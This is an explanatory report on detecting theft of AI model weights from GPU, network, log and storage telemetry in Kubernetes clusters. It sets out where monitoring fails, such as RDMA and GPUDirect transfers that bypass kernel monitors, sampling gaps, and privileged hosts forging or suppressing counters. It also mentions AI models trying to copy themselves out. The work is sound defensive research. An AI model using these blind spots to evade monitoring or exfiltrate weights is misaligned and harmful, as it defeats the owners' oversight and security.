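# Detecting theft of AI model weights from unusual GPU and network activity in Kubernetes clusters

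## What is model exfiltration, and why look for it in a GPU cluster?

Model exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of an AI model's weights out of the environment where their owner keeps them. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run the model. The weights of a large commercial model sit on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Many companies run these clusters with Kubernetes, software that assigns programs to machines. Operators already collect telemetry from the clusters, which is continuous measurement of things such as how busy each GPU is, how much power it draws and how much data crosses the network. If a theft disturbs those measurements, a monitoring program might detect it while the copying is still under way.

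### What the thief takes

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that training adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. A weight file is a very long list of these numbers, and it can be copied and used on machines other than its owner's.

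According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, an influential report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who has the weights file needs only two more things to use the model. One is enough computing power to run it, and RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The other is the architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together. The architecture is a much smaller secret, more employees know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

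Making the weights costs far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for hiding the layout of weights in GPU memory, points out that a competitor could serve a stolen model to customers at negligible marginal cost. Theft is also a safety problem because many of a model's safeguards are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

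The size of the file follows from a multiplication:

size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 1.8 trillion parameters (weights) at 2 bytes each takes up 3.6 terabytes (TB). A thief may not need all of it. Engineers often round weights to fewer digits to save memory. Models still perform decently at 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, so RAND advises defenders to assume that a thief would copy only that much. Many large models are also "mixtures of experts", which use only part of the network for any one input. RAND thinks that even a quarter of such a model's weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

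| What the thief copies | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 1.8 trillion × 2 | 3.6 TB |
| The same model at 4 bits | 1.8 trillion × 0.5 | 0.9 TB |
| A quarter of the model at 4 bits | 0.45 trillion × 0.5 | 225 GB |
| A model of 70 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 70 billion × 2 | 140 GB |
| A model of 7 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 7 billion × 2 | 14 GB |

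RAND's rule of thumb is to treat the effective size as at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. A large size still helps the defender, because transferring hundreds of gigabytes takes time and is hard to hide. But the weights in the last row of the table would fit on a memory stick, and RAND acknowledges that its advice on limiting output would stop working if much smaller models gained dangerous capabilities.

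### How the model gets onto a GPU

Training produces a model's weights, and inference uses them. The first stage of training, pre-training, uses the most computation and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs or similar chips. Post-training then refines the result. During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state that include its weights. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, without changing the weights.

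Model weights are more exposed during inference than during training. According to *CloakLM*, training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters under fairly tight control, while inference has to spread across rented chips, shared data centres and distant regions. The same checkpoint may serve millions of requests without changing. So the finished model, which is the version most worth stealing, also has the most copies in the most places.

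Kubernetes can manage both kinds of work. The smallest unit it runs is a pod, which holds one or more containers (packaged programs with everything they need). The machine a pod runs on is a node. A user submits a description of the pod, and Kubernetes finds a node with room, starts the pod there and can restart it if it fails. GPUs take some extra machinery, which Kubernetes' *Device Plugins* sets out:

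1. On each GPU node, a small program from the chip's maker, the device plugin, registers with the kubelet, which is the Kubernetes agent on that node. The plugin sends the kubelet a list of the node's GPUs.
2. The kubelet reports the number of available GPUs to the cluster's central control software.
3. A user submits a pod that requests, say, two GPUs. Kubernetes can place it only on a node with two to spare.
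4. As the container starts, the plugin returns the settings that give it access to those two GPUs.

If a cluster has several types of GPU, administrators can label the nodes by type so that a pod runs on the right one, as Kubernetes' *Schedule GPUs* explains. Under this scheme, a pod requests whole GPUs, and two containers cannot share one. This makes monitoring easier because a GPU's readings at a given moment belong to a single container, which a monitoring program can identify through an interface the kubelet provides.

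### Where a copy could leave

A model's weights sit in storage before they are used to generate answers, so storage is the first place where someone could copy them. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, written for Google's Kubernetes service, recommends an encrypted storage bucket that only specific accounts can read. An intruder who controls one of those accounts could copy the weights from a machine with no GPU.

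When an inference pod starts, it reads the weights into the node's memory, often through the node's disk. The weights then cross PCIe, the connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, into the GPU's memory. A 3.6 TB model is too large for one GPU, so the operator splits it across many. Someone with enough control over the node could also copy weights from its disk, its main memory or its GPUs' memory.

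Encryption protects part of this path. Google offers nodes that keep memory encrypted while the model runs, which protects the weights from the cloud operator and from a compromised hypervisor. Google Cloud says this does not protect against flaws in the application or against authorised users with node-level access. For those cases, the guidance is to restrict who can open a shell on a node or in a container, and to log all access to model files.

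An operator with many customers runs several replicas of the model, and each replica loads its own copy of the weights from storage onto GPUs. Training also leaves checkpoints behind. Researchers may copy the weights to another server for an experiment, and RAND lists such additional, less secure copies as a separate attack route.

This guidance focuses more on prevention than detection. Google's table of AI-specific threats that deserve an alert has seven entries, from prompt injection (hiding instructions in a model's input) to attacks that exploit response times, but it doesn't include the copying of weights.

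### The RAND report

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five classes of attacker and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

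| Level | Attackers it should stop | Monitoring that the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Uneditable records of all sensitive interactions; control of, or regular searches for, stray copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection; manual checks on samples of traffic |
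| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | An alert for anything outside known behaviour; hardware protection for the logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No new monitoring measure; far stricter isolation of the weights |

At SL3, RAND recommends anomaly detection that flags large increases in throughput, changes in traffic patterns, unusually long connections, a jump in the number of connections, and model outputs that no human could read. These signs all appear in the network or the model's outputs. RAND's monitoring measures do not include GPU counters, so using GPU counters to catch weight theft goes beyond its advice and needs separate evidence.

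The levels are also based on expert judgement, not measured detection rates. RAND's interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND made minor corrections to the report in June 2024, and later work has extended it without replacing it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns the report's fifth security level into a draft standard. Systems with direct access to the weights would have to sit inside "Weight Enclaves", each within one facility and with a physical cap on outgoing bandwidth. The cap should prevent theft even if every other measure fails. The draft also counts AI models that try to copy themselves out as a form of insider threat, but it has no measures specific to that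 threat yet.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), applies the same method to the know-how behind AI systems and counts 44 attack vectors. Some of that know-how can leak in a brief conversation, which traffic monitoring would not detect. Weights are a better target for detection because they are so large.

### Copying and imitation

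One of RAND's 38 attack vectors, distillation, is not exfiltration in the strict sense, because the original weights never move. An attacker sends a model many questions through its public interface, collects the answers and trains a second model on them to imitate the first. In the cluster, this looks like ordinary customer traffic, so defenders need to monitor accounts and queries; RAND suggests looking for anomalous numbers of them. GPU and network telemetry is of little help in detecting distillation, which is best treated as a separate problem.

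An attacker who already controls the server that runs the model could hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. This is exfiltration, even though the data leaves by the same route as a customer's reply. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies this attack and identifies two advantages for the defender: weights are large, and a model's work is largely predictable, consisting of matrix multiplications and text. The attacker's main advantage is the enormous number of legitimate calls that users make every day.

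### Alarms and errors

Security software looks for intruders in two broad ways. Signature detection compares activity with traces of earlier attacks, such as a malicious file or network address. It raises few false alarms, but it only catches attacks that someone has seen before, and there are very few public records of weight thefts. Anomaly detection instead learns what normal activity looks like and scores how far new activity departs from it. RAND's SL4 is a strict version of this, in which every communication must match one of a small set of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert until somebody can explain it.

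An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of theft, but it flags anything unfamiliar, including a new model's first day in service or a researcher's unusual experiment.

Three numbers measure how well such a detector works. Suppose it scores telemetry from one node in 10,000 windows of 30 seconds each, over about three and a half days. A theft is under way during 10 of these windows, and the other 9,990 are harmless. The detector flags 9 of the 10 theft windows and 100 of the harmless ones.

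- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of attack windows that the detector flags: 9 out of 10, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless windows that it flags: 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real: 9 out of 109, or about 8%.

The first two figures look respectable, yet eleven out of every twelve alarms are false. The cause is the rarity of the attack. If *p* is the share of windows that contain an attack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

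precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, most alarms come from harmless windows unless *f* is tiny too. If the example had one false alarm instead of 100, precision would rise to 90%. Each node produces 2,880 such windows a day, so a false positive rate of 1% across 1,000 nodes means about 28,800 false alarms a day, and on most days there would be no theft to find.

### An indirect signal

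Most GPU telemetry comes from NVML, NVIDIA's library for reading a chip's counters. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses nine of these counters, read once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory used, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction. Reading them adds no measurable overhead to the running workload. It also involves no access to the program's code, the weights or the training data, because the counters are only physical measurements of how heavily the parts of the chip are in use.

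That makes them easy to collect, and they suit the paper's task. Training a model in secret takes heavy computation, which shows in a GPU's power draw and utilisation. Copying a file needs no GPU computation, so an intruder with the right storage account could read all 3.6 TB of the example model without changing the activity of any GPU in the cluster. Some thefts should still be visible in the telemetry, because a copy taken from GPU memory would normally have to cross PCIe, and a copy sent out over the network adds to outgoing traffic. But loading a model also causes heavy PCIe traffic, and backups and checkpoints also move terabytes across the network.

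## What can be measured in a Kubernetes GPU cluster, and what escapes measurement?

Operators can record how busy each GPU is, which accounts issue commands, which files and connections programs open, how many bytes cross the network, and who reads from storage. Each of these records covers a different part of the route stolen weights might take, and each has gaps.

| Source | What it records | How often | What it misses |
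|---|---|---|---|
| NVML | Each GPU's utilisation, memory, power, temperature, clock speeds and PCIe traffic | Usually once a second | What the data was and where it went |
| DCGM | Finer GPU counters, including traffic between GPUs | Once a second by default, ten times at most | The same, plus the timing of short bursts |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to the cluster's control software | Every request that the logging policy covers | What programs do inside a running pod |
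| Kernel monitoring (Falco, Tetragon) | Programs started, files opened, connections made | Every event that a rule covers | Transfers that bypass the operating system |
| Network flow records | Addresses and bytes for each connection | Summaries, often every minute or more | The content, and sometimes the pod |
| Switch and network-card counters | Total bytes through each port | Running totals, read at any interval | The pod, the content and the final destination |
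| Storage access logs | The account, the file and the time | Every read, if the operator turns this on | Copies taken from a node's disk or memory |

### GPU counters and profilers

NVML provides GPU readings with the least overhead, but its two utilisation figures are easy to misread. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* reference page defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one program was running on the GPU. Memory utilisation is the percentage of that period during which the GPU's memory was being read or written. It does not measure how full the memory is, so an idle GPU holding a complete set of model weights has a memory utilisation near zero. The sample period is between a sixth of a second and one second, depending on the GPU.

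NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) reads more detailed hardware counters. One is SM utilisation, which NVIDIA's *Profiling* calls "SM Activity" and defines as an average over all of the GPU's computing units. Over one second, SM utilisation is 20% if a program occupies a fifth of the units for the whole second, or all of them for a fifth of it. NVML's GPU utilisation would be 100% in the first case and 20% in the second.

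DCGM also measures traffic over PCIe and over NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. The nine NVML counters in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* do not include NVLink, so they would give little sign of weights moving between GPUs inside a server. DCGM's traffic figures are averages, so a gigabyte transferred in one second gives a reading of 1 GB/s whether it moved steadily or in one burst. NVML's PCIe reading covers only 20 milliseconds, so a program that takes it once a second measures 2% of the elapsed time. A transfer lasting minutes should still show up, but a short one could fall between readings.

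Reading these counters adds little overhead, though the DCGM ones require administrator rights. A GPU cannot always read every counter at once. When it can't, DCGM alternates between groups of counters and estimates the rest, and at high sampling rates it can return zeros. On the T4, NVIDIA's example, the computing counters conflict with one another, but DCGM can read PCIe, NVLink and memory activity without alternating.

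None of these counters identifies the operation that caused a reading. Profilers do, but they add more overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari) reports an overhead of 1,200 to 5,300% for WAVE, a monitoring proposal based on NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute. At that rate, an hour's work would take between 13 and 54 hours. Some profilers are far lighter. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2026) reports a running-time overhead of 5% and 0.7 GB of data per hour for Torch Profiler, but Torch Profiler needs access to the application.

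*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) also used profiling, comparing GPU programs with recordings of trusted runs. Under controlled conditions, it detected up to 100% of attacks such as memory corruption. However, the software could only profile work in its own program context, and sampling was slow. The researchers also note that operators often disable access to performance counters because an attacker can use them to infer secrets. Their proposed alternative, checks built into the chip, would slow programs by 4.6% on average and require changing the GPU's design.

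Running a profiler can also interrupt lower-overhead monitoring. Both use the same hardware, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's profiling counters before starting a profiler. During the pause, those readings are blank for every GPU under that DCGM service, so an engineer's debugging session can leave a gap in the record that resembles tampering.

### Which pod was using the GPU?

A rise in PCIe traffic is hard to investigate without knowing which program caused it. Kubernetes clusters usually get that information from DCGM-Exporter, an NVIDIA program that runs on each GPU node:

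1. When a pod starts, the kubelet assigns it particular GPUs and keeps a record of the assignment.
2. The kubelet offers this record to other programs on the node through its pod-resources interface, which the Kubernetes (2020) project declared stable in version 1.20.
3. DCGM-Exporter reads the counters for every GPU on the node.
4. It looks up each GPU in the kubelet's record and labels the reading with the pod's name, as *Monitoring GPUs in Kubernetes with DCGM*, a discussion on NVIDIA's site, explains.
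5. A collector such as Prometheus, a common monitoring database, fetches the labelled readings at fixed intervals and stores them.

The label identifies the pod but not the process inside it or the person who started that process, so an investigator also needs the audit log. Attribution also depends on an accurate list of GPUs from the device plugin. SentinelOne's *GPU Device Plugins*, a security company's account of the risks, warns that a compromised plugin could under-report a node's GPUs and keep some for hidden work.

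GPU activity is harder to attribute to a pod when pods share a GPU. Under time-slicing, programs from different pods take turns on the whole chip, and NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says DCGM-Exporter cannot link readings to containers in this mode. NVML reports utilization for each process, but these readings may not help much. *Questions on per-process GPU utilization*, a user's post on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes two processes that used 20% and 30% of a GPU when each ran alone. When they ran together, NVML reported 50% for one and 0% for the other.

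According to *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), time-slicing prevents two programs from computing at the same moment, but one program's data copies can run during another's turn. PCIe traffic during a pod's turn may therefore belong to a different pod. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs side by side on different computing units, but they still share memory bandwidth.

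NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature avoids most of this attribution problem. It divides a GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own memory and computing units, and DCGM can report readings for each partition. MIG is therefore the better choice for operators who want to share GPUs and still attribute activity to individual workloads. The problem rarely arises with the largest models, because they fill many whole GPUs. It matters more for small models and researchers' experiments.

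### Audit logs and storage logs

Commands to a Kubernetes cluster go through its API server, the entry point to its control software. The audit log records who sent each request, when, from which address, and what it concerned. Administrators write a policy that determines whether the log keeps only these details or also the full text of requests and replies. Logging the full text takes more space and can copy secrets into the log. If an operator runs a cluster without such a policy, the cluster keeps no audit log.

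The audit log is good evidence of preparation, such as a new pod that mounts the folder with the weights, a changed permission, or a shell opened in a serving container. It doesn't record what the person types in the shell. An intruder who enters through a flaw in the served application, or who logs in to the node directly, may not send any requests to the API server and so may not appear in the log.

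Storage access logs come closest to recording the theft itself, because they show which file was read. A cloud storage service can log every read of a checkpoint, with the account and network address it came from. Operators generally have to turn this logging on in both Amazon's and Google's services. Amazon's server access logs usually arrive within a few hours and are not guaranteed to be complete, so they are better suited to investigations than to live alerts.

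These logs also contain many legitimate reads, since each replica of a model reads the same file when it starts. A thief who uses the serving system's account leaves entries that differ from legitimate ones only in time, address or frequency. Once a node has its copy, the storage log does not record copying from that node's disk or memory.

### Monitoring from inside the operating system

A program must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or contact another machine, usually by making a system call. Linux's eBPF feature lets administrators attach small programs to these calls, after the kernel has checked that the programs are safe to run. Falco, an open-source security tool, compares system calls with a set of rules and can raise an alert when, for example, a shell starts inside a container. Tetragon, also open source, can monitor functions deeper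 in the kernel and kill a process that breaks a rule. Both tools add the pod's name to the event.

This kind of monitoring responds to events, so it can catch a connection that lasts a tenth of a second. Its overhead rises with the number of events. Recording each time a program opens a file adds little overhead, but recording every small read by a busy training job can add a lot. Under heavy load, a monitor may drop events.

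In *eACGM*, Xu, Xie and Chen (2025) applied eBPF to AI software. They attached probes to calls in CUDA (NVIDIA's programming layer for GPUs), Python, PyTorch and the library GPUs use to communicate, and added NVML readings for each process. They injected faults into the training of a small language model on two nodes, and the system classified 65% of samples correctly for hardware contention and 85% for network faults. These results are weaker than they sound because the data had about five normal samples for each faulty one, and a program that always answered "normal" would be right about 83% of the time on data with that mix. The probes yield detailed records, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether they could help catch an intruder.

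### Counting bytes on the network

A flow record gives the two addresses, the ports, the number of bytes, and the start and end times of one connection. Cloud networks, switches and Kubernetes network software can produce these records. Flow records support several checks RAND recommends, such as flagging unusually long connections. Encryption makes little difference to them because they do not include the content of the traffic.

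Flow records are delayed and can be hard to trace to a pod. Amazon's flow logs group traffic into ten-minute intervals by default, or one-minute intervals on request, and some systems examine only a sample of packets. When a pod sends traffic outside the cluster, the node often replaces the pod's address with its own. A flow record from the edge of the network then identifies only the node, so the operator needs a second record from inside the cluster to find the pod.

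Switches and network cards keep simpler counts of all the bytes passing through each port. Reading them adds almost no load. Because the counts are running totals, a monitor that reads them every ten minutes still gets the full amount and loses only the timing, whereas a GPU traffic rate sampled every ten minutes could miss a large transfer entirely. Port counts don't show whether the bytes were a stolen checkpoint or a backup, but they include traffic from every program.

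### Transfers that bypass the kernel

Training splits a model across many machines, which constantly exchange data. Clusters speed up this exchange with RDMA (remote direct memory access). *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) explains that the network card handles the transfer and accesses the machine's memory directly over PCIe, without involving the operating system or the main processor. In one form of RDMA, a remote machine can read memory that a node has opened to it, and no program on that node takes part in the read.

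A kernel monitor can usually detect the setup of an RDMA connection, because a program uses system calls to get access to the network card and register the memory it will use. The data then moves without system calls, so Falco or Tetragon might record that a pod set up a connection but not whether it carried a kilobyte or a terabyte.

NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage can also move data directly from a disk or network card into the GPU's memory, bypassing the machine's main memory. The program still opens the file through the kernel, but a monitor that adds up ordinary reads would miss the bytes transferred this way.

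The bytes still cross hardware that can count them:

- RDMA traffic adds to the totals on network cards and switch ports. The card's hardware counters are the ones to use, as the operating system's own totals may leave RDMA out.
- Data that enters or leaves a GPU by either direct route normally crosses its PCIe link, so it raises the PCIe counter.
- A remote storage service can log the read at its own end.

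Containers complicate the first of these counts. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes how one physical card can appear to the host as several virtual devices, with each container getting direct access to its own. If the card keeps totals for each virtual device, the operator can still attribute RDMA traffic to a pod. Otherwise, the operator has only the combined total.

RDMA mostly moves data within a cluster. Weights bound for the internet would normally have to pass through a gateway, where the operator can again count the bytes. The blind spot is therefore worst in the early stages of a theft, such as moving weights from a closely watched serving node to a machine with looser controls.

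### What the operator and the customer can each measure

All of this assumes that one organisation controls the whole cluster. Many AI companies rent GPUs, in which case neither the company nor the cloud operator has the full set of records. According to Chen and colleagues, the operator can read hardware counters on the host but cannot look inside the customer's virtual machine, while the customer can trace its own software but often lacks permission to read the host's counters.

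A node's operator can observe more of what happens in a container than in a virtual machine. Containers share the node's kernel, so the operator can watch their system calls. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles most of its system calls internally. For virtual machines, the operator therefore can't use tools that need probes in the customer's software, such as eACGM, unless the customer installs them. Chen and colleagues built Unveil, a monitor that uses only host readings and adds less than 2% overhead. It is designed to find configuration problems that slow AI workloads down.

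The customer knows more that is useful for detecting weight theft, including which file contains the weights and when a replica should load them. The operator's measurements are more independent, because an intruder who takes over a customer's virtual machine can alter the logs inside it but ordinarily can't change the operator's counts of network traffic. Confidential computing hides more from the operator by encrypting a workload's memory. It also encrypts the PCIe link to the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) notes, so the operator cannot read the data that crosses it. The two parties could detect theft better by comparing records than either could alone, but they would need an agreement to share them.

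### When an intruder controls the node

Most monitoring software runs on the machine it monitors, so an intruder with administrator rights on a node can interfere with the readings. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes the company's own agent as "in-band" because it runs this way. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-centre chip, has no built-in log that the host cannot alter. Kernel monitoring has the same weakness, since the intruder may control the kernel.

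A customer who controls only a container or virtual machine normally can't change the host's readings. A dishonest administrator can, and so can an intruder who escapes from a container and takes over the node. Both could also copy weights from the node's memory, so the telemetry is least reliable against the people who could most easily steal the weights.

Sending records off the node immediately protects the ones already sent from later tampering on the node. It also helps to compare the node's readings with those from equipment the intruder may not control. If the node's agent reports little network traffic during an hour when the switch port it connects to carried 200 GB, one of the two readings is wrong.

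Rahman and Tajdari consider three stronger protections necessary before anyone can rely on GPU telemetry against a hostile operator. The first, still a proposal, is a protected path for reading the counters, so that the monitor gets its values from a source the host cannot change, such as secured firmware on the GPU.

The second is signed telemetry. A key in the hardware would sign each reading, and the monitor would include a fresh random number in each request so that nobody could replay readings from a harmless day. Parts of this exist. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, a generally available monitoring service, checks cryptographically that a GPU is genuine and in its expected state. NVIDIA's GPU Health page describes an agent that signs this evidence with certificates stored on the device. But the page describes signatures only for evidence of the GPU's integrity, not for each power or traffic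 reading. A genuine GPU could therefore pass the check while software on the host alters its readings.

The third protection, secure boot of the monitor, is the most advanced. With confidential computing, the hardware signs a measurement of the software that a protected virtual machine loads at launch, and a remote party can verify that measurement before trusting the machine. An operator could use this to confirm that the right monitor started, but the measurement wouldn't reveal an intruder who broke into the monitor after launch. Monfared and colleagues also point to low-cost, practical attacks on NVIDIA's confidential computing, and NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from its threat model.

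Another approach is to measure traffic from a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. If the operator prevents the host from managing the card, an intruder with full control of the host still can't rewrite the card's traffic counts. Chen and colleagues cite a system called Pulse that uses a DPU to infer how a training job divides its work. Pulse requires changes to the communication library on the host, but a theft monitor that only counts outgoing bytes would not. A DPU can't directly read the GPU's counters or measure a copy that stays on the node. For detecting weight theft, it still looks like the most practical of these remedies, because it measures traffic leaving the node, which matters most, and companies already sell the hardware.

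Monfared and colleagues try to do without trusted counters. Their monitor sends the GPU a calculation and times the answer. A slow reply suggests that other work is using the chip, and a variant of the test checks whether data is in the GPU's memory. The tests could expose hidden computation, but they use power and GPU time. They are also poorly suited to detecting theft, since copying a file may hardly slow a calculation.

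### Missing readings as a warning

In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) argue that gaps in telemetry, which monitoring systems often fill in, deserve attention in their own right. They studied production GPU nodes at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, using incident records from January 2025 to February 2026. In seven of the incidents they examined, a GPU had "fallen off the bus", meaning that the node suddenly lost contact with it, and five of those seven had complete telemetry.

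In these five cases, temperature, power and utilisation gave little or no consistent warning. The clearest signal was that readings from some or all of the node's GPUs disappeared. On 12 June 2025, they disappeared many hours before the centre's health check detected the fault. Checking only that the monitoring program still responds may miss this, because the program can keep reporting on the node's other GPUs.

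The evidence covers only five incidents, and the researchers used the drop in telemetry to set the time of each failure, so the readings vanished at that time partly by definition. They also report that adding data about the monitoring system itself raised one detector's average warning time from 20 to 70 minutes. That result applies to gradual temperature drift, which they identified from the GPU readings, and not to the sudden losses. All of the incidents were hardware faults, not attacks.

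The finding still has a modest use in security. An intruder who disables a monitor also makes readings disappear, so a theft detector should store the number of GPUs expected on each node and raise an alert when one stops reporting. Most of these alerts will have ordinary causes, such as a failed GPU, a driver restart, or a profiling session, and operators can dismiss many of them by checking the maintenance schedule. Alerts deserve urgent attention when a node's readings stop while its switch port continues to send data.

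## What does normal activity look like in training and in serving?

A large training job keeps hundreds or thousands of GPUs working in step for weeks, constantly exchanging data with one another. A serving pod processes requests as they arrive and sends back small amounts of text. Both normally produce sudden changes in power use and traffic, so an operator has to know which changes are routine before treating one as suspicious.

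### A training job over time

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) is one of the most detailed public records of a training job. Lablup, a South Korean company that makes cluster-management software, analysed 55 days of measurements from the training of Solar Open, a language model with 102 billion parameters. The job ran on 60 nodes with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each.

At the start of each session, the nodes read the latest checkpoint and the training data from shared storage, and reads across the cluster surged to about 230 GB/s. Loading took 33 minutes on average. Traffic to storage then fell almost to zero because each node kept the data it needed in its own memory.

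After loading, a training job repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. Each GPU runs its share of a batch of text through the model.
2. The GPUs work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. Engineers call these corrections gradients.
3. The GPUs combine their gradients over the network, so that every copy of the model makes the same update.
4. They update the weights and fetch the next batch.

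No GPU can move on until the exchange is complete, so one slow node holds up the whole job, and healthy nodes show similar activity. When a GPU failed in October 2025, the count of hardware interrupts on its node fell from about 300,000 per 30 seconds to between 70,000 and 100,000, while the counts on the other nodes stayed steady. The other nodes in the same job are therefore a useful baseline for a training node, even when the whole job speeds up or slows down.

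GPU utilisation stayed above 99% during stable training. That figure doesn't show how GPUs alternate between computing and communicating within each step, because NVML also counts the small programs that handle communication as GPU activity. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) reports profiler measurements from a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs. In a benchmark run that trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 256 of them, the profiled GPU spent 81.7% of each step computing, 16.4% communicating and 1.9% idle.

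In Lablup's data, the steady pattern broke about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, when the job saved a checkpoint. Utilisation dipped while the GPUs copied their state to main memory, and the nodes then wrote it to storage. Each save moved 1,295 GB and took about 18 seconds by Lablup's estimate. The weights alone would take up 204 GB at 2 bytes each. The save was about six times larger because it also included the optimiser state, which is needed to resume training but not to run a stolen model.

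For most of the run, these saves were regular, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes. But when the engineers switched to training on longer texts, the interval rose to 3 hours 19 minutes, then later fell to 1 hour 22 minutes. A detector trained on the first schedule would have flagged both changes.

Power use follows the same rhythm. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded GPU power every tenth of a second during 405 serving runs and 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. During fine-tuning, power rose and fell with each step and dropped close to the idle level during each checkpoint save. Other routine work causes larger swings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) measured power while training the image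 generator Stable Diffusion on 16 nodes with four H100 GPUs each. When the job paused to evaluate the model, the nodes' combined power swung between about 12 and 48 kilowatts.

### Crashes and restarts

In 2024, Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites 466 failures over 54 days of that training, or one every 2.8 hours. That count includes some planned stops, and Lablup reports 419 unexpected interruptions.

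Smaller clusters fail less often in total but at a similar rate per GPU. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days, and Konishi and colleagues recorded 21 faults in three months on a Japanese cluster. The daily rate per 1,000 GPUs was about 0.5 failures for Meta, 0.6 for Lablup and 0.3 for the Japanese cluster, although the three counted failures differently. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every half hour.

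Jiang and colleagues also studied 428 failure reports from a large cloud company's training platform, where the jobs used 941 GPUs or similar chips on average. Of these failures, 21.3% happened while the job was starting, 57.5% were crashes during training, and 16.6% were hangs or slowdowns. A hung job may send no RDMA traffic even though its pods are still running.

Each time a job restarts, its nodes read a complete checkpoint again, and it may take several attempts to recover. Lablup tracked 12 series of automatic retries, with 73 attempts in total at a median interval of 11 minutes. Only a third of the series succeeded. Repeated large reads of the same checkpoint are therefore a common sign of a broken job.

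People also stop jobs on purpose, so it is normal for a week of steady activity to end abruptly. On the Japanese cluster, jobs that users cancelled accounted for 73.5% of all GPU time. Users usually cancelled them because the model had stopped improving or the run was no longer useful.

### A serving pod

A new serving pod first loads the weights into GPU memory. In the *LLM-PowerTrace* recordings, start-up has two fairly steady power levels, with short bursts as the software prepares its programs. The weights then stay in memory during any time the pod spends waiting for requests.

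When a request arrives, the model first processes the whole prompt at once, in a phase called prefill. It then generates its answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. For each new token, the GPU has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text so far. Computing power therefore limits the speed of prefill, and memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode.

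Whether prefill or decode takes longer depends on the request. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, ran Qwen2.5-7B on one A100, an older NVIDIA chip, to generate 128-token answers. Decode took most of the time for short prompts, but prefill took longer once prompts reached about 2,000 tokens.

Prefill also draws more power than decode. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80–90% of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40–60%. For an H100 rated at 700 W, that is 560–630 W for prefill and 280–420 W for decode. In practice, a server handles many requests at once, and new ones join while others are partway through their answers, so its power draw reflects a changing mix of the two phases.

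| State | Hardware and model | Reading | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | H100 | 72.5 W per GPU | Vercellino and colleagues |
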